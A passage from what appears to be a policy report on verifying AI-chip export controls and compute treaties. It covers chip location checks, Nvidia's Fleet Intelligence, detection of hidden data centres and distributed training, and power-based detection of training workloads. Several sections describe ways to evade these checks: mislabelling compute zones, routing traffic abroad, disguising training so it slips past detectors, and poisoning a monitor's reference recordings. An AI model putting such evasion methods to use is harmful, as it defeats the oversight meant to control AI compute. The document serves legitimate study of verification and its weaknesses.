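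Visits give the most evidence of where chips are, but only for the day of the visit. Jensen Huang said Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). Senator Elizabeth Warren disputed this at the December hearing, citing reports that Megaspeed's chips were turning up in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Both could be right, because someone could move the chips after a correct count.

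Avellar recommends combining the methods. Timed replies would cover every connected chip, and an unusual result would lead to a video call or a visit. This would suit BIS, which has a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar doubts that the $450 million the administration requested for 2027 would be enough.

### The H100 demonstration and the cost estimates

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of the method on Nvidia H100s, using landmark servers from Google's ordinary cloud service. This suggests that chips already in use can sign the replies and that a government could rent its landmark servers instead of building them. But a verifier using rented servers would have to trust Google about where they are. The article doesn't give the number of chips, the distances or the error rates, so we can infer little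 from the demonstration about how the method would perform near the Chinese border.

Published costs differ by a factor of up to about 50. In 2024, IAPS estimated that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It expected to need several dozen landmark servers at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At the top of those ranges, 36 servers would cost, over three years:

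36 × ($3,000 + 3 × $6,500) = $810,000

Transformer cites a different IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year. That comes to $7.5 million to $37.5 million over three years.

Most of the gap comes from the two versions' different goals. The cheaper version only has to show that chips are outside restricted countries. North America, South America and Western Europe would each need only a few landmark servers because no restricted country is nearby, and most of the rest would go to Asia and Eastern Europe. The more expensive version puts servers near major data centres worldwide. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) similarly refers to research that achieved good accuracy worldwide with fewer than 500 servers. The yearly price per server is also about four to twelve times higher in the more expensive version. IAPS called its 2024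 prices extremely tentative, and they cover little beyond hosting and maintenance.

Transformer presents the million-dollar figure as the possible cost of rolling out the firmware update, but IAPS itemised only server costs. Neither estimate itemises the chipmakers' engineering work or the staff who would follow up failed checks.

Even so, the servers are cheap. The largest version would cost $12.5 million a year, or $1.25 per chip a year for a stock of ten million. Staff would probably cost much more, because if 2% of 5,000 data centres failed a check each month, investigators would have to contact 100 sites.

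### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The largest system in use that reports the location of AI chips comes from Nvidia, which built it mainly to help customers manage their data centres. Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves. It stressed that the software could read data from a chip but not change how the chip works. Nvidia made the finished product, Fleet Intelligence, generally available for free in May 2026.

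Customers install a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia, the agent collects power use, temperature, utilisation, memory errors and the state of the connections between chips, and sends this data to Nvidia's cloud service. It also runs an attestation check on each chip once a day or on request.

These signed checks work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* explains that Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, can run the agent without them, although the H100 can attest through Nvidia's confidential-computing software. The installation check also accepts the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace generations, according to Nvidia. For all these older chips, an auditor would have to trust identifiers that pass through the owner's computer. The signed checks also don't apply to servers in confidential-computing mode, so the customers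 most concerned about secrecy can't use them.

For each server, Nvidia's *Get inventory report* lists a city, country and coordinates, along with internet addresses, serial numbers and the result of the latest firmware check. It doesn't explain where the coordinates come from. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had developed tracking software that estimates location from network delays and other chip data. If Fleet Intelligence relies on delays, its accuracy depends on distances and network routes, as with any other timing method. If it relies on internet addresses, an owner could hide a server's location by sending its traffic through another country.

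An operator can give an auditor a copy of this inventory with Nvidia's digital signature. According to Nvidia's *Reports*, the signature proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has changed it since. It can't prove that the recorded location was correct. Operators can also filter the report by group, tag or site before downloading it, so a genuine report might leave out half the servers. An auditor should ask for a report covering the whole fleet and compare it with purchase records or a registry.

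Some of the location information comes directly from the operator. According to Nvidia's *Inventory*, the "compute zone", a label for servers in the same physical or cloud location, is whatever the operator's agent sends. An operator could label a server in Shenzhen "Johor". An administrator can also uninstall the agent with one command, but the inventory records when a server left the service, so an investigator could begin with those servers.

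Nvidia has gradually made the optional tool compulsory for some customers. By November 2026, cloud companies in South-East Asia reportedly had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware noted that the tool remained voluntary for others and that Nvidia did not automatically receive every customer's location data.

Nvidia announced a wider requirement on 30 November, the day before three days of congressional hearings on the company began. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that companies outside the United States that rent out Nvidia chips must use the tool and that its records will be used in BIS audits. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces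 lawmakers*.

The announcement left out much of what an auditor would want to know. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say how it would verify locations. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* added that the company had not disclosed any penalties.

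Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. If the "tens of millions" of chips that the company says are in service means 20 million, the tool covers:

100,000 / 20,000,000 = 0.5%

The share would be 1% if the tool supported only half of those 20 million. Nvidia's own cloud service uses "hundreds of thousands" of chips, so the total may be smaller than the number Nvidia runs itself. The total is also only about a quarter of ChinaTalk's estimate of 378,000 smuggled chips.

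Most current users presumably joined by choice, and a smuggler is unlikely to volunteer. Coverage should rise as the new requirement takes effect, but it applies to cloud companies that rent out chips, so a front company that claims to want chips for its own research might not have to enrol.

### The trials still to run

The most urgent test needs few AI chips. Researchers could rent ordinary servers in data centres around Johor, Hanoi, Bangkok and other places near smuggling routes, and time replies from landmark servers for several months. This would show how often the timings can rule out China as the location of an honest site, using limits of 100 and 150 km per millisecond, and how many landmark servers each region needs. IAPS based its guess that more than half of honest chips might fail at the stricter limit on what it called "a moderate amount of experimentation".

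The number of sites matters more than the number of messages. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of honest sites fail, researchers would need to test about 300 sites with no failures. A million messages from one building can't replace those sites, because the messages all leave through the same few cables.

A smaller trial on real AI chips should measure how long each chip model takes to sign a reply and how much that time varies with temperature, firmware and workload. If signing takes 20 milliseconds and varies by 5 milliseconds, the variation alone adds 500 km of uncertainty to the chip's estimated distance. Chipmakers could then decide whether current firmware is good enough or whether they need to add a distance-bounding protocol.

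Independent testers should also try to defeat a complete system. They would control the server and its network connection, as a smuggler would, and would succeed if the verifier accepted a false location. Fleet Intelligence is an obvious candidate. Nvidia has published the agent's code, so outsiders can see what it collects, but they would need Nvidia's cooperation to test how the cloud service works out a location. The testers could start by changing the agent, sending its traffic through another country, and shutting it down before moving the server, to see which raises an alarm.

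Checking stored and disconnected chips requires equipment that hardly exists yet. A portable landmark server would have to work with several makers' chips and resist tampering when an inspector leaves it unattended in a hotel room. A counter of operating hours would need memory that survives a power cut and can't be rolled back by the owner. Researchers would also have to show that neither device could copy a customer's data, because the owners of disconnected clusters are the least likely to let an inspector plug in an unknown machine.

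## Detecting linked chips and undeclared data centres

A location check can show that a company's 1,000 chips are in Johor, but not whether they are linked. Linked chips can train one large model because they can constantly exchange data, which is difficult for chips in separate offices.

### How much data training moves

Developers usually train a large model by giving each group of chips a copy of the model and different text to learn from. At every step, each group calculates gradients, which are small corrections to the model's weights. The groups average their gradients before the next step.

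Scher and Thiergart estimated this traffic for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. Meta trained it mostly in groups of 128 H100s, and each step took about 6.2 seconds. At two bytes per gradient, each group has to send:

405 billion × 2 bytes / 6.2 seconds = about 131 gigabytes per second

A group of chips training a model has to receive as much data as it sends. When the group runs the finished model, only text has to enter and leave. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this requires no more than about 85 kilobytes per second, 1.5 million times less than training.

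The table shows how long one link of each type would take to send a full set of gradients, about 810 gigabytes.

| Link | Speed in one direction | Time to send 810 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Within a server: NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between H100s | 3,600 gigabits per second | 1.8 seconds |
| Within a site: one network port | 400 gigabits per second | 16 seconds |
| Between sites: an ordinary internet connection | 0.1 gigabits per second | 18 hours |

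A group of 128 chips with one port each can share the work and finish in a fraction of a second. Blackwell chips double the NVLink speed, and the newest network cards double the port speed. Companies can also connect distant sites with private fibre, which is far faster than the internet connection in the table.

### Chips that report their neighbours

A chip could sign a list of the chips on its fast links, along with the amount of data it has exchanged with each. An inspector could combine the lists into a map of the cluster. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100 already counts the data that crosses NVLink and the chip's connection to the rest of the server. But Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, and the paper describes them as weak against an owner who wants to cheat. The chipmaker would need to protect the counts and include them in the chip's signed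 attestation report.

The map would not extend beyond the server or rack, because data leaving it passes through network cards and switches that the owner controls, so a chip can't identify the chip at the other end. It can still measure how much data it exchanges. In the Llama example, training moves about one gigabyte per second per chip in each direction, while answering questions moves less than one kilobyte. A chip that exchanges a gigabyte every second for weeks is probably part of a larger job, although that job could be something other than AI training, such as a weather simulation.

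Honest users would lose little speed, but they would reveal how busy their chips are. Cloud companies already collect similar information, including network layout and traffic, for billing and maintenance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates those records as usable now, but each company can see only its own chips.

### Monitors on network cables

An inspector who doesn't trust the chips could put a separate device on the cables between them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call these devices network taps and think some versions could work with existing chips. The paper mainly proposes using taps to check the computation itself, which the next section covers. To detect links, a tap only has to record how much data passes and where it goes, not what it contains.

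Monitoring every cable would take a lot of work. One reference design for 8,192 chips uses 256 switches connected to the servers and another 36 to connect those switches to each other. But the remote-access rule only requires finding out whether two buildings work as one system, and an inspector could do that by monitoring just the cables that leave each building. Honest operators would have to let outsiders install equipment on their networks and trust it not to leak data or fail.

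Baker and colleagues list the design and manufacture of suitable taps as an open problem, though existing products might be good enough. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables that bypass the taps.

### Chips sold in fixed sets

Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, have proposed selling chips in fixed sets that communicate at high speed only with one another. A company could buy 50 sets of 16 chips and run 50 separate jobs, but it couldn't easily combine all 800 chips for one training run. The chips could enforce this limit by checking one another's device keys before opening a fast link.

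This would inconvenience honest buyers. A growing company couldn't merge its old chips with new ones, and a technician couldn't replace a failed chip with any available spare. The maker would need a secure way to authorise changes, which smugglers would try to exploit.

Fixed sets will also take time to develop. Current chips lack the function, and makers could add it later only to chips that already have suitable firmware. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga suggests a commercial incentive to develop it. Under his proposal, a company in a less trusted country could import 200 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, or 1,700 if the chips had approved security features. Fixed sets could qualify, but Burga warns that many such features still need substantial research. He wrote the proposal for a licence exception in the AI Diffusion Rule, so it would need a new legal basis.

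### Caps on outside bandwidth

Scher and Thiergart propose a similar limit for chips already in use. Chips in a group of 128 would keep their normal links to each other, but special network equipment would limit the group's outside connection to 1 megabit per second. Cameras and inspectors would check that nobody had changed the equipment, so inspectors wouldn't need to see the customer's code or data.

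To choose the limit, Scher and Thiergart started with the 131 gigabytes per second above. They assumed that a determined developer could exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, so the training run would need only 13.1 megabytes per second. The limit of one megabit per second (0.125 megabytes per second) is about 100 times too slow for that run but still enough for a finished model's text traffic. Developers have since shown that they can compress gradients 146-fold, which would make the limit about 70 times too slow.

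The cap would inconvenience some honest users. Loading a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that briefly opens the full connection, for instance once every 48 hours. Models that produce images or video might need a higher limit. The chips would also need a shielded enclosure, because a hidden 5G connection of 500 megabits per second would be 500 times faster than the cap.

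In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that this system would take less than two years to develop. It would work less well if future training consists mostly of a model generating its own training data, because groups could do that with little communication. It also applies only to declared sites, where inspectors can control the cables.

### Training on many small, undeclared sites

A developer could avoid inspection by dividing chips among sites too small to require reporting. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models this strategy. The paper, from the same institute as the draft treaty, assumes that each site stays within the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents and has an ordinary 100-megabit internet connection. It also assumes that the developer can train for up to 740 days while a regulator actively searches for the sites.

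The sites would use DiLoCo, a family of methods in which each site trains its own copy of the model for several steps before exchanging compressed updates with the others. This saves bandwidth but wastes some of the computation. In Rahman's model:

useful computation = computation performed × η

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

The first factor covers the loss from exchanging updates less often, about 2 to 10%. The second covers the loss from compression, only about 1%. The third is usually the largest, because copies trained on different data diverge, and averaging them can waste between 10% and 85% of the work. The last factor applies only when several sites have to share one copy of the model.

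A further penalty, χ, reflects the limited memory at each site, which forces the developer to train a smaller model for longer than would be efficient in a large data centre. For a target of 10^25 FLOP, the sites perform about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, of which about 10^25 is useful because η is 0.37. With χ at 0.625, the resulting model is only as good as one trained efficiently in a single cluster with 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

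The table gives Rahman's cheapest configurations for four targets. The last column includes the memory penalty, and the costs cover hardware but not electricity or staff.

| Target (FLOP) | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost | Equivalent run in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 32 H100s | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | 544 GH200s | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25, as for Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | 31,250 A100s | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
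| 10^26 | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Training a model on scattered chips is feasible but becomes very inefficient at large scale. In one well-linked cluster, 75,296 H100s could do 10^26 FLOP in 38 days at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. Scattered across 4,706 sites, the same chips might need up to two years, and the resulting model would perform only as well as one trained with about a fifth of that computation.

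The two-year limit also depends on the treaty. Rahman assumes the treaty would slow progress in chips, algorithms and spending, so a long project would still be worth finishing. In today's market, a rival who started later with better technology would overtake any run longer than about four and a half months. Rahman says even six-month runs would exceed the legal thresholds, but they would produce weaker models.

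In the model, reducing each site's connection from 100 to 10 megabits per second raises the cost of the 10^25 run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. Rahman nevertheless rejects a general limit on internet speeds, because it would have to cover ordinary households too. Monitoring internet traffic looks equally unpromising, because each site would send less than 40 megabits per second, in encrypted form, and could vary the pattern to resemble other traffic.

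### The largest runs across distant sites

The largest published DiLoCo-type training run produced Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet on volunteers' computers. The run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of Rahman's smallest target and 1/200 of the largest. The computers spent 94.5% of their time calculating instead of waiting for data, and the model matched Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023.

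Covenant-72B makes Rahman's 10^24 case quite credible. The larger cases are much less certain, because Rahman based the main efficiency factors on experiments with models of up to 16 billion weights and no more than 16 copies. Rahman's model extends those results to up to 250 times more copies. It also assumes the developer has enough good training data, which may not be true at 10^26 FLOP.

Companies with private fibre have trained on a far larger scale. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023, and Scher and Thiergart cite public estimates that it used 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips, or about 49,000 to 78,000 chips. Google's network was fast enough for the usual training method, in which the sites exchange data at every step. Companies don't always publish where they train, so there may have been larger multi-site runs since.

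An inspector looking for private fibre between large data centres could check for leases, construction work and heavy traffic, and a monitor at each building could measure the traffic. Dozens of small sites on ordinary internet connections leave much less to find, and an inspector would need different evidence to detect them.

### What registries and location checks could do about it

Rahman recommends a chip registry with location checks, and rates it highly effective against companies and other private groups but only moderately effective against governments. Training spread across many sites needs more chips than training in a normal cluster, so a developer would find it harder to obtain them all without appearing in the registry. Investigators could visit the sites if the chips reported their locations, and would know to look for the chips if hundreds stopped reporting.

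The registry would have to include every AI chip, even in clusters below the reporting threshold. It would also need reliable ownership records, because each of the 34 sites in the 10^25 run could belong to a different shell company. Unregistered older chips are another gap, because a developer could combine them with newer chips in the same run.

A limit on memory would help too. Rahman's cheapest 10^25 run uses sites with 2,304 gigabytes of chip memory each, and the paper proposes a cap of 1,280 gigabytes for sites that don't register. Under that cap, a developer would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, which would give investigators many more to find. The cost of the run would also rise by about half, though that wouldn't stop a government.

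### Looking for power and cooling

An undeclared data centre still needs electricity. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 1,000 of them draw up to 0.7 megawatts, and the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling add more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a round figure of 1 megawatt per 1,000 H100s, while *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) uses about 1.5 megawatts. The lower figure is about what 900 American homes use.

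Estimating the number of chips from a site's power use is less reliable, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and uses 237 megawatts for its computing equipment, or 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. It projects that by late 2028 the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents and use 395 megawatts, or 0.44 kilowatts for each. An inspector who still assumed 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent would then miss more than half of the site's computing power.

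Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat, so large data centres need cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. Epoch AI counts and measures the fans and chillers in these images, then checks its power estimates against building permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* inferred that two buildings were in use from colour distortions caused by spinning fans and from cars parked at the entrances. TechSpot reported that the power estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, depending on fan speed.

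Images also don't show who is using the chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that it may miss obscure sites, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that Epoch AI had located about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it had traced 15.7 million to an owner. They think further work could reduce the number of chips with no known owner to about a million, which would be a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

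### The size at which a site blends in

Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical limit for satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if the owner isn't trying to hide the site. The table summarises their reasons.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | How common similar sites are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | About 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide |
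| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 data centres worldwide |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial electricity customers |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a cooling tower on such a small building would stand out. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a shipping container.

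The 10-megawatt limit comes from one study that tested software for recognising data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish a firm limit. An intelligence agency may also do better with sharper images and other sources.

Electricity records can also make innocent sites look suspicious. A data centre's power use stays fairly constant day and night, unlike that of most offices, but refrigerated warehouses and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The American government has identified 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use, so regulators don't know how many innocent sites they would have to visit.

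### Deliberate hiding places

The 10-megawatt figure doesn't apply if the owner tries to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A government could put the chips underground, release the heat into a lake or river, or build the data centre inside a power station so that its electricity never crosses the public grid. It could also convert a factory that already uses a lot of power. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that it still makes aluminium.

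Teague and colleagues consider undeclared data centres more likely to be underground or disguised on land than on the seabed. They found that power and cooling would be manageable for 100,000 H100s underwater, but repairs would be a serious problem. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times over 54 days, about once every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by hand, which they can't do inside a sealed capsule. The owner would also need specialist cable-laying ships, and only about 60 exist.

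### Records and people

A hidden data centre usually leaves traces before anyone switches it on. Builders need permits, transformers and chillers, and the owner has to pay for the chips and move them across borders. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests comparing customs records with declared sites and requiring banks to flag large purchases of AI hardware. A smuggler can use shell companies to avoid both checks, and a country that makes its own chips may leave no customs record.

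People who work on the project may be a better source. Rahman's 625-site run would need staff to buy, install and repair hardware at every site, and any of those workers could report it. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report export violations. Such rewards are less likely to work inside a government project in a country where informants risk prison.

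Inspectors could follow up these leads with short-notice visits. A treaty that took effect in 2011 allowed the United States and Russia each to make 18 such inspections of the other's nuclear facilities a year. Inspecting one small AI site could expose the rest of the network through the site's equipment, staff or payments. Ideally, inspectors would visit several suspected sites at once, because some newer training methods allow training to continue after a site is lost.

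### What on-chip research can add

No on-chip function can report a hidden site if the owner keeps the chips offline. Hiding chips would be less useful if they stopped working without a regularly renewed licence, but such licensing is a way to control chips, not find them.

On-chip functions can still narrow the search. If 5,000 registered chips in one region stop responding within a month, investigators can look for a building that has just begun to draw about 5 megawatts. They can compare electricity records and satellite images from before and after the chips stopped responding, instead of searching every industrial building in the country.

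Researchers could also develop a protected log of each chip's past neighbours. If inspectors found one smuggled chip in a repair shop, they could use the log to identify other chips from the same cluster. The log would need memory that the owner can't erase, and it would cover only direct links unless network cards and switches also signed their reports. Honest owners might object that a resold chip would reveal how they had arranged their data centres.

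The search methods need a blind test. Researchers could ask companies for permission to include known data centres of 1 to 10 megawatts, mix them with warehouses, hospitals and factories, and see whether analysts can identify the data centres from images and electricity records. If the analysts found all 29 data centres in a random sample, researchers could be 95% confident that the method finds at least 90% of similar sites. The share of other buildings mistaken for data centres would provide the missing false-alarm rate.

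## Verifying what the chips are used for

Suppose a company has 10,000 linked H100s in one building and says the chips run a chatbot. Their identities and location would be the same if they were secretly training a new model, so inspectors also have to establish how much computation the chips did, whether it was training, inference or something else, and whether the company's account is true and complete.

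By late 2026, several teams had distinguished training from inference on real chips, but no one was known to have built an operation counter whose results an owner couldn't falsify. This is not the order the tasks' apparent difficulty would suggest, since counting operations sounds like the easiest of them and proving that an account is complete is clearly the hardest.

### Counting operations

The H100 counters that record link traffic are among the chip's performance counters, small circuits that count events inside it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, others count floating-point operations, instructions and memory accesses. An inspector could read the totals at the start and end of a month. If 10,000 H100s had done 10^25 FLOP in that month and the company's declared work accounted for only 3 × 10^24, the company would have to explain the rest.

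A counter records every operation the chip executes, including repeated and useless ones, so its total could exceed the figure a developer calculates from the model's design. The counter would also need a separate total for each number format, for the same reason that a legal threshold must specify a format.

The bigger problem is that the owner's software reads the counters, so it could report a lower number or repeat last month's. A trustworthy total would need the same protection as a count of operating hours: memory that the owner can't reset and a fresh signature from the chip. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, add that the monitoring program needs protection too, because an owner could swap it for one that approves everything. The protected readout and monitoring firmware do not exist yet, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham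 (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

Chipmakers could build a meter into new chips instead. One design in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one, but no single protective casing would cover them all.

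*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* describes a method that is meant to work without trusted firmware. It estimates how busy a chip is from the timing and memory behaviour of test tasks run on it. The method doesn't rely on the owner's counters, but the tests still run on hardware that the owner controls.

### Estimating computation from power use

An inspector who doesn't trust the chip could put a meter on its power cable, since every operation uses energy. But some operations use far more than others. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured about 0.8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for the least energy-intensive 8-bit operations and 19.5 for the most energy-intensive 32-bit ones. Even within one number format, the energy varied by roughly a factor of two depending on the numbers the chip was multiplying. A dishonest owner could run the declared work with as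 little energy as possible and use the energy saved for hidden work, and the meter would still show a believable total.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work a meter could fail to rule out, even if inspectors had confirmed that the declared work ran in 16-bit arithmetic. With their A100 measurements, the limit is:

hidden work = the smaller of (2.14 × h + 0.26) and 2 × (1 − h)

Here h is the share of the chip's 16-bit capacity that the declared work uses, and the result is the hidden work as a share of that capacity. The first expression depends on how much energy the owner can free up. The second depends on the chip's free time, doubled because an A100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. At h = 0.42 both come to 1.16, so the meter could miss hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's 16-bit capacity.

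This is a worst case that perhaps no real program could reach. In a test, the team hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity while using the same total energy as a run with no hidden work. Inspectors could lower the limit by re-running the declared work on their own chips to learn how much energy it needs. The limit fell to 5.9% under the assumption that they do this and several other favourable assumptions, including that each hidden operation uses as much energy as an operation in part of a real language model.

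But re-running the work helps only if inspectors know the clock speed of the owner's chip, and no independent way to measure it is in use. Without that measurement, the limit stays near 100%. An antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock speed, so this method is a good research target.

An owner who could hide 41% of the capacity of 10,000 A100s would complete 10^25 operations in about 90 days. An owner who could hide only 5.9% would need 21 months. No one has tested whether these percentages hold for a whole data centre. The tests used individual chips and their built-in energy counters. A meter on a building's electricity supply would also pick up cooling and power losses, which would leave room to hide more computation.

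### Recognising training

Training produces a repeating pattern of chip activity that inference lacks. At each training step, the chips run the model forward on some text, work backward to calculate corrections, and then update the weights. Inference needs only the forward part. The backward part takes about twice as much computation as the forward part. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw briefly drops.

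Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a chip's ordinary readings reveal this pattern. They recorded nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop card to the B200. A program that learned from labelled examples could tell training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. The program had no access to the model, the data or the code, so an honest company would reveal little about its work.

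The program also wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that wasn't training. At that rate, one round of checks on 10,000 chips running only inference would produce about 300 false alarms. Inspectors would have to wait for repeated alarms from the same chips before acting.

With a probe outside the chip, inspectors don't need to trust the owner's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of an H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it hadn't seen. An owner can't falsify this signal without changing the work, but inspectors would need to install and guard the sensors. The experiment also covered only one chip.

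Such recordings could reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a model's design, and even its weights, from a chip's physical emissions. Their sensor took 10 million readings a second, but accuracy barely changed when they kept only one reading in 256. Researchers should find out how slowly a sensor can take readings and still detect training, and whether the slower recordings would still reveal such secrets.

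Inspectors might need only one power meter to detect AI training in a whole building. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all calculate and then all exchange data, roughly once a second, so the building's power draw pulses. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this signal and wrote a program that follows the pulse as it speeds up and slows down. The program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to about a third.

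The building-level result is promising but untested on a real data centre, because companies keep such power records private. The team also had to invent its own model of how inference uses power. Other repetitive work, such as running a model on a large batch of documents, could cause false alarms.

Network traffic can also help show what chips are being used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a program that used power, network traffic and chip activity to identify AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody was trying to deceive it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that traffic inside a server would help much to distinguish training from inference, because developers spread a model across several chips for both. They suggest using network equipment to restrict chips to inference. If one group of chips holds a model's early layers and another holds the later ones, a network that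 carries data only from the first group to the second would allow inference but block the backward pass needed for training. This would probably need custom equipment, and they don't know how easily an owner could get around it.

### Mixed and disguised work

Accuracy drops when an owner mixes training with other work. A program trained only on honest examples recognised 52 to 60% of Rahman and Tajdari's runs that disguised training as inference. After training on other disguises, it recognised 87 to 100% of those runs.

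The disguises that were hardest to detect came from an attacker who could study the detection program. One tactic was to run a copy of the program and pause training whenever the copy rated the activity as more suspicious. These tactics initially evaded detection up to 94% of the time. After Rahman and Tajdari retrained the program on some of them, it caught 43 to 87% of the others. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips. This is encouraging because large training runs always need many chips, but the tests used no more than eight.

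In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, the hardest training to detect was LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Its updates are very short, and the attacker hid them among long stretches of inference. The program detected 48 to 88% of these runs, or at least 98% with an extra rule that checked for the dip in power during each update. The four disguises tested reduced the attacker's training speed by 28 to 69%.

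These programs have to learn from examples of cheating, so they may miss new methods. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that uses recordings of only the permitted work and flags anything that looks different. On an H200, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training that alternated with inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

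This approach needs honest reference recordings, because the monitor sets its alarm level at the score that 5% of one set of them exceed. When Kimpson added 18 recordings of training to the 340 honest ones, training made up just over 5% of the set, and the alarm level rose so far that the monitor missed all of one kind of hidden training. The monitor gave no sign of a fault and still caught more than 99% of openly run training, so a simple test wouldn't have exposed the problem. Inspectors would therefore need to control the chip while they make the recordings. The experiment also used a very small model, with 168 million weights.

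An owner can disguise the pulse that training creates in a building's power use by varying the amount of work in each training step. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but the meter still detected 87% of the disguised runs within a day. In a trial with a small model, the disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result. A battery could flatten the pulse without slowing the training, so inspectors would need a meter between the battery and the chips, or one on the battery itself.

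Some rules allow small training runs and forbid large ones, so detecting training isn't enough to enforce them. A company allowed to fine-tune its models would trigger a training detector every day, and inspectors would still have to find out how large each run was. Developers also train reasoning models partly by having them produce many answers and learn from the best, so a forbidden run could consist mostly of inference.

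### Checking a declared training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check the details of a training run without giving inspectors the model or the data. It has five steps:

1. The chip's firmware occasionally logs a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights.
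3. Inspectors choose chips at random and collect hashes of their snapshots.
4. For each snapshot, the developer provides a hashed version of the matching transcript.
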